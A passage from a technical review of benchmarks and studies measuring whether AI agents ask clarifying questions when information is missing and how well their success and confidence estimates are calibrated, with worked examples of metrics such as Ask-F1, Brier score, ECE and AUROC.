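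They compared this with simpler strategies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tuned these strategies for each penalty per question, while their own method needed no tuning. In the game with animals and diseases, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with their method at the three lowest penalties and worse at the two highest. At a penalty of 0.05, it scored 5.01 points, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The method is supposed to stop when another question isn't worth the penalty, so it probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

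Other methods score a question by how much uncertainty it removes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, rewards questions that narrow down what the user wants. Such a score can mislead an agent if the uncertainty doesn't affect its decision. Asking who attended the call with operations might resolve a lot of uncertainty about the meeting without helping the agent set the timeout.

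Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the version that maximised the reduction in uncertainty was about as accurate as the version that maximised the value of the answer, but it asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On simulated cooking tasks, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the value-based method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions asked about five times as many questions as the value-based method and satisfied 44%. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than the value-based method.

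Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method also allows for users correcting a mistake later. If corrections take little effort, acting on a guess can be a good way to get information, because the user will say what is wrong. When simulated users could correct answers, only this method reduced the total number of questions and corrections. But guessing works only if the user notices the mistake, which could take weeks in the timeout example.

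Standard agents don't seem to start making this calculation when given more time to think. In the same experiments, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort, and its answers improved only inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the additional reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether it needs more information.

All three methods compare asking with acting on what the agent already knows, and leave out the option of searching further. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for tasks in which an agent freely alternates between questions and intermediate actions, as a coding agent does. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions whose answers are useful only together. To choose between a question and another search, an agent would also need an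 availability estimate, and none of these experiments tested how accurate such estimates are.

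## Testing whether an agent asks when information is missing

Testing whether an agent asks when it should requires tasks in which asking is clearly the right choice. This is rarely clear in ordinary tasks, because the agent might find the answer in a file or make a good guess. Researchers therefore usually take a task with complete instructions and hide something the agent needs.

### How to build a test

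For the timeout task, a tester could start with a version in which the developer asks for 12 seconds, and then follow these steps:

1. Run the agent on the complete version. If it can't do the task even when it has the value, its later failures are no guide to whether it asks at the right time.
2. Replace "12 seconds" in the request with "the value operations agreed on".
3. Check that the agent can neither find the value nor guess it. This means deleting it from tests, documentation and old versions of the files, then running the agent several times with no way to ask. If a run still ends with 12 seconds, the tester should delete the value more thoroughly or choose one that is harder to guess.
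4. Give the agent a way to ask. A person or another language model holds the value and reveals it only in reply to a relevant question.
5. Record every question, whether it concerned the missing value, and whether the agent then completed the task.

The test should also include tasks that give the agent all the information it needs, or an agent that asks about everything would look good. To test searching in particular, the tester can build a matched pair of tasks that differ only in whether the agent can find the needed information. For example, the operations notes would contain the agreed timeout in one version but not in the other. A good agent would use the notes if they contain the value and ask if they don't. The three benchmarks described below (LHAW, HiL-Bench and Ambig-SWE) instead compare complete requests with incomplete ones, so they can show whether an agent notices a gap but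 not whether it can tell when a search is likely to succeed.

### Three ways to hide a detail

Pu and colleagues automated most of these steps in LHAW, a method for making a task's instructions incomplete. They applied it to three existing collections of tasks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents pick and use the right tools; TheAgentCompany, in which they do office work for a simulated software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which they fix problems in real programs. They kept only tasks that agents could finish, or at least half finish, when given full instructions.

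A language model picks out each detail in the instructions and labels it as part of the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file name, or background context. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how badly the task would fail with a wrong value and how easily an agent could recover the right one. The priority for removing a detail is

importance × (1 − ease of recovery)

The name of a file the agent must create might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the task fails if the name is wrong and the agent can't work it out. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could list the folder's contents and perhaps identify the file.

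LHAW can then delete the detail, make it vague or make it generic. One spreadsheet task asks for sky-blue header cells and gives the exact colour code. Deletion leaves only an instruction to change the background colour. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version for "an appropriate color". The vague wording makes clear that there is a right answer, while the generic wording seems to leave the choice to the agent.

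Pu and colleagues tried all three ways of withholding information on about 230 candidate versions of the office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the versions with details deleted, 28% of those with generic wording and 19% of those with vague wording. The benchmark they released uses only deletion, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

### Checking whether the detail matters

The scores for importance and ease of recovery are only a language model's estimates. Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on each incomplete version several times, with no way to ask, and record which parts of the task each run completes. They classify a version as:

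- **outcome-critical** if every run fails
- **divergent** if at least one run succeeds but the runs end differently
- **benign** if every run succeeds, so that the agent reliably works out what is missing

Removing a detail can also create a different task that is complete in itself. For example, deleting the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users. An agent that returns the full list has completed the new task correctly, but the original grading would count this as a failure. When all runs fail in the same way, Pu and colleagues use another language model to check whether the task has changed like this, and they discard the versions where it has. Of the 285 versions they released, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign.

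Missing information may still be obtainable even when a version is outcome-critical. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three runs in a row 34% of the time (0.7^3), so a few failed runs can't rule out a lucky guess. The agents may also have overlooked a file that contains the answer. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can sometimes recover a deleted detail by exploring, because LHAW changes only the request, not the files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical programming tasks without asking. In some of LHAW's tasks, an agent that keeps searching may therefore be making the right choice.

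### What a question gains

To measure how much asking helps, Pu and colleagues gave the agents a tool for asking the user questions. They also told the agents that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. GPT-4.1 usually played the user and had access to the original instructions.

The table shows the percentage of incomplete tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts, first without the tool and then with it. The number in brackets is the percentage of runs in which the agent asked a question.

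| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | Gain per question (MCP-Atlas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 → 78 (73%) | 32 → 39 (48%) | not reported | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 → 71 (73%) | 29 → 35 (79%) | 79 → 79 (11%) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 → 74 (97%) | 34 → 40 (87%) | 69 → 91 (81%) | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 → 72 (63%) | 32 → 37 (18%) | 69 → 73 (12%) | 0.16 |
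| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 → 65 (50%) | 32 → 36 (32%) | 73 → 72 (0%) | 0.15 |

The same model can ask often on one kind of task and rarely on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of tool-use runs but only 11% of programming runs. Some of the programming runs didn't call for a question, because about a third of the tasks were benign. But on the outcome-critical programming tasks, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 0% to 71%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 45% to 48%.

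Gain per question is the increase in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions across all runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas with 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. With 100 tasks, this is about one more task solved for every six questions. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but needed about fourteen questions for each additional task. Small differences in this column mean little, because some of the paper's counts conflict. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is listed as asking 186 questions, but asking in 73% of 300 runs would take at least 219.

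A higher gain per question isn't always better, since an agent can raise it by asking only the most obvious questions. When Pu and colleagues varied how busy the user was, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions on MCP-Atlas when the user was a waiting supervisor and 124 when the user was a busy executive. Its gain per question, measured by the parts of tasks it completed, was higher with the executive (0.13 compared with 0.09), but its total gain was lower (16.7 points compared with 25.6). Which behaviour is better depends on how much an interruption disrupts the user, which gain per question doesn't measure.

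The agents with the tool also receive additional instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to a user. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question in the programming runs, yet it completed 7 percentage points more of the work when it had the tool. Either the instructions helped or the difference was due to chance. A tester could check by giving agents the same instructions and a tool that always replies that nobody is available.

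### Making sure that no search will help

In HiL-Bench, asking is the only reliable way to succeed. Trinh and colleagues asked trained specialists to plant three to five blockers in each of 300 tasks. Half the tasks are programming problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions from BIRD that the agent answers by writing a database query in SQL. One database question is about the number of "quick pit stops", but "quick" is not defined. The specialists edited the code, databases and business rules as well as the requests. They kept a registry, which the agent cannot open, of the 1,131 answers that resolve the blockers.

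A blocker has to meet seven criteria:

- It could plausibly arise in real work.
- It prevents the agent from completing the task correctly.
- It has one definite answer.
- The agent can't find the answer by guessing or by searching for as long as its step limit allows.
- Its answer doesn't reveal the answer to another blocker.
- The answer appears nowhere but in the registry.
- It fits the task, so that a reasonable engineer might think of it.

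Trinh and colleagues also collapse each programming project's history into a single entry so that an agent can't find the answers by looking up what a file contained before they edited it. Someone building a timeout test should do the same, because a deleted value often remains in old versions of the files.

They then run agents on each task to check that its blockers are necessary and sufficient to explain a failure. The blockers are necessary if the reference models solve the task at most 5% of the time without a way to ask. They are sufficient if at least one model succeeds close to 90% of the time when it has all the answers. If agents fail without the answers and succeed with them, the missing information very likely caused the failures.

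Both checks apply to the task as a whole, so a task with four blockers could pass even if only one mattered. The benchmark relies on human reviewers, who examine each task in five or six rounds, to catch trivial blockers. A tester could check whether a blocker matters by giving the agent the other three answers and seeing whether it still fails.

### What the simulated human leaves out

When an agent asks a question in HiL-Bench, the language model Llama 3.3 70B compares it with the blockers in the registry. If the question is about one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues compared this judge with human labels and found that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and that it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four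 blockers will have at least one question rejected about 31% of the time (1 − 0.91^4) and will have to rephrase it.

The judge rejects questions that are too broad and answers only one part of a question about several blockers. In the timeout example, it would reject "What settings should I use?", and an agent that asked for both the timeout and the retry limit would get only one. A real developer would probably give both. LHAW's simulated user can do so too, although Pu and colleagues still treat combined questions as a fault. A language model reviewed the runs and found problems with the phrasing of questions in 97% of those where GPT-5.2 asked any, mostly because GPT-5.2 had combined several questions into one.

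Stored answers prevent the simulated human from making things up, which can happen when a model writes the replies freely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. Of the answers the agents received to their questions, 78% added details that were not in the task and 9% conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Someone who writes a simulated user should therefore check its answers before blaming the agent for a failure.

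Simulated users also reply instantly, whereas a real developer might take an hour. Under the stopping rule, a long wait can justify a long search, so these tests probably overstate how useful frequent questions would be at work. The actual delay can't justify an agent's failure to ask in these tests, but the agent may still act as if it would have to wait a long time, because it has no evidence of how fast the user replies until it has asked once.

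### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with two percentages. Question precision is the share of its questions that are about a real blocker. Blocker recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two values. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look like a reasonable strategy.

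Now suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks one question, which resolves one of them. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%, so its Ask-F1 is 40%. This is much higher than the score of the agent that asked 50 questions, but the agent still can't complete the task correctly, because three blockers remain.

Ask-F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, which may not match the user's priorities. Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks two questions, each of which resolves a blocker, and stops. Another asks eight questions and resolves all four. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the second has the information it needs to finish. If a wrong result would have serious consequences, avoiding it is worth four unnecessary questions. Testers should therefore report precision and recall separately, along with the share of tasks the agent solves.

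The Ask-F1 score also doesn't depend on when the agent asks. An agent that asks for the agreed timeout after four steps and one that asks after eighty both get 100%. The score can therefore reveal a silent guess, but not a long search that ends in a good question. To find such searches, the tester also has to record the number of steps before each question.

### How often the agents asked

The table shows the main HiL-Bench results from Trinh and colleagues. A task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts was correct.

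| Model | Solved with all answers | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
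| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Even the best of these models solved fewer than half as many database tasks when it had to ask for the missing information. On programming tasks, none of them resolved more than 37% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill gaps with familiar patterns, whereas an undefined business term is easier to notice. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

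The success rates understate how well the agents ask, because a single unresolved blocker makes an attempt fail. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. This is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. The same calculation gives about 1% for GPT-5.4 on database tasks, but it solved 17.3% of them, probably because its successful questions were concentrated in a few tasks.

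Low recall doesn't show why an agent failed to ask. The agent may have been too confident in a guess, expected to find the answer itself, decided a question wasn't worth asking, or not noticed that information was missing. The results are good evidence that these agents asked too little, but much weaker evidence that overconfidence was the reason.

Claude's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it couldn't explore. The drop was largest for missing and ambiguous information. For example, an agent has to see that a database contains seven similar rating columns before it can ask which one counts as the overall rating. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

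A test that makes agents ask all their questions at the start would miss such cases. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has agents clarify a client's requirements before they build a program from scratch, and it scores the questions and the finished program separately. This works when there is no existing code to explore. But it can't show whether an agent would stop searching and ask, because the questions come before the work starts.

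### Recognising when nothing is missing

Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent avoids asking questions when the instructions are complete. An agent that always asks a few questions as soon as it has difficulty might score well but still annoy people in real use.

In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested agents on both complete and incomplete tasks. They took 500 reports of software problems and had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each with much less detail. Each agent received the full or short report at random, with neutral, moderate or strong encouragement to ask questions. The neutral instructions said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate ones told it to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and the strong ones said asking was critical to success.

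In the table, the first figure is the percentage of incomplete tasks on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the percentage of complete tasks on which it asked unnecessarily.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
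| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Llama asked almost every time when strongly encouraged to, and Qwen never asked. Both made the right choice only about half the time, no better than chance. If a test had included only incomplete tasks, Llama would have looked excellent. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that made fewer mistakes of both kinds with strong encouragement than with neutral instructions, and it chose correctly on 89% of tasks.

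The gaps in the short reports should have been easy to spot, since most of the code and error messages were missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real reports with missing information tend to keep more technical detail, so agents may find their gaps harder to spot. The study counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read ten files before asking an excellent question would have counted as failing to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that models rarely recover if they don't ask early, but HiL-Bench shows that exploring first can be necessary. The table may therefore overstate how often the more careful agents fail to ask.

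In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions, with GPT-4o playing a user who had the full report. All six models solved significantly more tasks than they had with the short report alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given full reports, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. Most of these agents could get useful answers when they had to ask, though they rarely asked unprompted.

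Part of the benefit may have come from questions the agents didn't need to ask, because the simulated user could also tell them which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of tasks when it obtained file locations and 38% when it didn't, though the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty. Qwen did slightly worse with the locations (52% compared with 55%), and in the logs it sometimes searched for the files again after the user had named them. A test that measures only the improvement from asking will reward questions the agent could have answered itself. In HiL-Bench, such questions lower precision.

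### Results for newer models

Scores on HiL-Bench rose quickly during 2026. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4. In May, the best result across both kinds of task was still around 30%, according to *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026). By October, Scale Labs' leaderboard showed 80% for Muse Wonder 1.0, 67% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard doesn't name the measure, but its earlier figures match the overall success rates in the HiL-Bench paper.

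If these are success rates, the best agents now get most of the answers they need on this benchmark, though they may still miss some in any one attempt. By the earlier calculation, an agent that resolves each blocker 80% of the time would solve about 79% of tasks with four blockers within three attempts. Part of the improvement may also come from training on similar tasks. Two thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public, and Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model's questions by rewarding it for asking relevant ones.

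According to Trinh and colleagues, the instructions in HiL-Bench also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something from the files. The wording of the instructions made a big difference in Ambig-SWE, so a high score on HiL-Bench doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask when its instructions don't mention asking.

The results of *PersonaCUABench* are less encouraging. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements unstated, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. These rates are not directly comparable with success on HiL-Bench, because not every case had something missing. The models asked 609 questions in total, but only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were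 unrelated to any requirement.

Even a well-chosen question often failed to help. When agents on information tasks asked about an omitted requirement, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). They met the same requirements 61% of the time when they worked from the original request, which included them. A test should therefore check whether the agent uses the answer as well as whether it asks.

Runs in which an agent asks a question can look worse than runs in which it doesn't because the tasks were harder. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked more often on tasks that they also tended to fail with the original request. Within the same task, four models did better in runs with a question and five did worse. To measure the effect of asking, a tester has to decide which runs allow questions, as Pu and colleagues did, instead of comparing runs by whether the agent chose to ask.

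## Asking the agent how confident it is

A log of the timeout task can show that an agent searched for eighty steps, but not whether at step sixty it still expected to find the value. The most direct way to find out is to ask the agent for a probability. The answer is useful only if the question is about a definite event and the tester later compares the answer with what happened.

### What to ask, when and in what words

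"How confident are you?" could refer to the next search, the number 30 or the whole task. A better question specifies the event and what help is available, such as "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your final change will contain the value operations agreed on, if you can't ask anyone?"

Some wording changes affect a model's answer much more than others. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked two models how long tasks would take, varying the question over 4,100 sessions. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by about 10%. Asking how long a skilled professional would need, rather than how long the model would need, made the estimates three to four times as long. Testers should therefore make clear whose success they are asking about.

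The researchers also asked agents to rate their own work, using two different wordings. In one experiment, agents had to print a score from 0 to 100 before they stopped, "estimated from your own sense of effort". In another, a separate message after the run asked, "How well did you do?" A reader of *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post on this research, objected that the first wording could also be read as asking how hard the agent had tried, and suspected that the second might hint that the work was poor. The two wordings went to different models, so the scores can't show whether the reader was right about either one.

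When to ask depends on the decision the estimate is meant to inform. An estimate before the work can help a developer decide whether to hand over the task, and one after the work can help decide whether to check the result. To find out when an agent should stop searching, the tester needs estimates during the search. On short tasks, an advance estimate may not be a real prediction, because a model that reasons before it answers may solve the task first. Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning in their short tasks for this reason.

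Asking the question can also change the run. An agent that has just estimated its chance of success at 20% may search differently from one that nobody asked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoided this for some of their questions by copying finished sessions and questioning the copies. A tester could do the same halfway through a search and let the original agent continue without seeing the question.

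### Scoring the answers

Suppose two agents each work on eight tasks, and a search can find the missing information in only four of them. After a few steps, each agent states its availability estimate. Agent A gives 0.9 every time. Agent B gives 0.9 when a search can find the information and 0.7 when it can't.

Mean overconfidence is the average estimate minus the share of cases in which the event happened. It is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for B.

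Over N cases, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate p and the outcome y (1 or 0):

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Agent A's squared error is 0.01 on four tasks and 0.81 on the other four, which averages 0.41. Agent B's errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar estimates into bins and compares them with outcomes. Each bin's gap is the absolute difference between the average estimate and the share of cases in which the event happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of all cases. A has one bin with a gap of 0.4, so its ECE is 0.4. B has a bin at 0.9, where the information was always there (a gap of 0.1), and a bin at 0.7, where it never was (a gap of 0.7), so its ECE is also 0.4. B's ECE is higher than its mean overconfidence because its estimates of 0.9 were slightly too low, and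 ECE adds that gap where mean overconfidence subtracts it.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. The eight tasks form 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. B ranks all of them correctly, so its AUROC is 1. A ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

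| | Mean overconfidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Agent A, with every answer reset to 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Resetting A's confidence estimates to 0.5 removes its overconfidence and gives it the same Brier score as B, but the estimates still don't help decide when the agent should ask. If a question counts as 20 steps and each step has a 10% chance of success, then under the stopping rule an agent should ask once its estimate falls to 50%. The reset agent would therefore ask immediately on all eight tasks, including the four where it could have found the answer itself.

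B's raw estimates are all above 50%, so B would keep searching on every task. But a tester who notices the pattern can have B ask whenever its estimate is below 80%, and B will then ask on exactly the right four tasks. No threshold can do this for A, because A gives the same estimate on all eight tasks. Recalibration would replace that estimate with a better one, but it would still be the same for every task.

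A method that also considers the task might work better. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) has a model criticise its own reasoning and state its confidence. It then shows the model how confident and how accurate it was on the most similar earlier problems, and asks it to revise the figure. In principle, this could lower A's estimate for agreements made in calls and leave it high for library defaults.

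### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues collected success estimates at several points on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They published the results in February 2026, so the models are no longer the latest. A typical task required changes to about 107 lines in four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not change it.

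Before the work, the second agent saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards it reviewed the finished change, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for bugs before estimating. The table leaves out the estimates made during the work.

| Model and actual success rate | When it estimated | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
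|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
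| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models were far too confident at every point in the table. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, so a reviewer that always gave 50% would have done better, with a score of 0.25. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates on failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of estimates on solved tasks were below 30%.

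Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after a neutral review, even though they were based on less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers grow more confident when a change looks plausible. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent that estimated beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was that it didn't know the exact name of a setting. The agent that reviewed the plausible-looking solution gave 82%, but the solution failed.

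The intervals are too wide to confirm this pattern. Only one of the seven in the table lies entirely above 0.5, and the before and after intervals overlap almost completely. The sample contained as few as 22 successes for Gemini. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks, so even 400 tasks would leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.06 in each direction.

During the work, average estimates fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. This brought all three averages closer to the actual success rates, although Claude's ended up 10 points too low. But the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude still barely separated successful runs from failed ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52 at the last checkpoint, close to chance. Gemini's AUROC improved from 0.49 to 0.64. A fall in confidence can predict failure only if it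 is larger in runs that fail, and Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A rule that stopped Claude's runs after a sharp drop would therefore have stopped somewhat more of the successful ones.

Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet" but don't establish its cause. The second agent may have reacted to seeing unfinished work. Claude's average was 17% three quarters of the way through and 61% once the change was complete, which fits this explanation. The instruction in the second agent's prompt to consider signs of confusion may also have contributed.

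Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell by about the same amount on solved tasks (11 points) and failed ones (12 points), so they became less inflated but no better at telling the two apart. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve to past estimates and outcomes, did much better and reduced the model's ECE to 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failed tasks would help a tester identify failures, but neither difference was statistically significant. The search for bugs also took nearly twice as many steps and cost more than twice as much.

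A model's preference for its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about their own changes and each other's. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's changes higher than its own, by 19 points.

An agent doing a task may give different answers from a second agent watching it. When Barkan and colleagues questioned Claude Sonnet models during the models' own work, the models became more confident, not less. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the difference in results may not be due to which agent was asked.

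Failing at jobs only partly corrected the models' estimates. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row and learned the result of every job it accepted. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. By the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to decline about half the jobs by the fifth offer, although its estimates fell much less. It had become more cautious than its estimates suggested, so a tester should compare an agent's estimates with its choices.

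### Separating a hard task from an unclear request

A low success estimate may mean that the task is difficult or that the request is incomplete, but only an incomplete request is a reason to ask the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had agents report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the agent's confidence that its next action will help complete the task. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the request has only one correct interpretation, to 1, when critical details are missing. The agent had to ask for clarification whenever request uncertainty reached 0.5, the level at which the user probably has a preference that the request doesn't mention.

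Matsnev tested this with five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, on simulated online shopping and household tasks. Half the requests were incomplete. A shopping request might leave out the colour, and a household request might say "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. In two comparison methods, the agent reported only a single confidence score, and only one of these methods let it see the score again at later steps.

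Matsnev used F1, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, to score whether the agent asked on the right tasks. On household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68 with two numbers, compared with 0.50 and 0.39 for the single scores with and without memory. On shopping tasks, the averages were 0.46, 0.21 and 0.18. These improvements are large, but the single-score results were weak. An agent that asked on every task would score 0.67, with perfect recall and 50% precision. GPT-5.1 did clearly better than that agent on household tasks, where it made the right choice 76% of the time, but it was right on only 44% of shopping tasks.

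The improvement may come from the new method's longer prompt rather than from separating the two numbers. That prompt tells the agent to be meticulous, describes what an unstated preference looks like and requires it to ask above the threshold. The other prompts only tell the agent to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. Giving the single-score agents the longer instructions would show how much the second number adds.

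All five models were overconfident with every method and on every set of tasks. For GPT-5.1, ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Part of this gap may arise because Matsnev defines action confidence as belief in the next action but compares it with whether the whole task succeeded. An agent can be right that opening the operations notes is a good step and still fail to set the right timeout.

In one of the tests, a confidence score appeared to predict success but mostly reflected the length of the run. Matsnev combined the confidence values from all the steps of each run into a single score, in one version by taking their geometric mean. On the standard household tasks, this score separated GPT-5.1's successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the method. Replacing the confidence values with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing 1 by the number of steps gave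 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, so length alone could separate them from successes. Anyone who tests confidence estimates from long searches should check that they predict more than the step count does.

Reporting more numbers may also distract the agent. Average success was 28.6% when the agent reported a single score, 27.8% when it could see its earlier scores, and 27.0% when it reported two numbers. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra demands on the model's reasoning, but differences this small could be due to chance.

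### Estimates of time and quality

An agent can overestimate both how long a task will take and how well it did. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three recent models to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long 83% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while the median runs took 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively.

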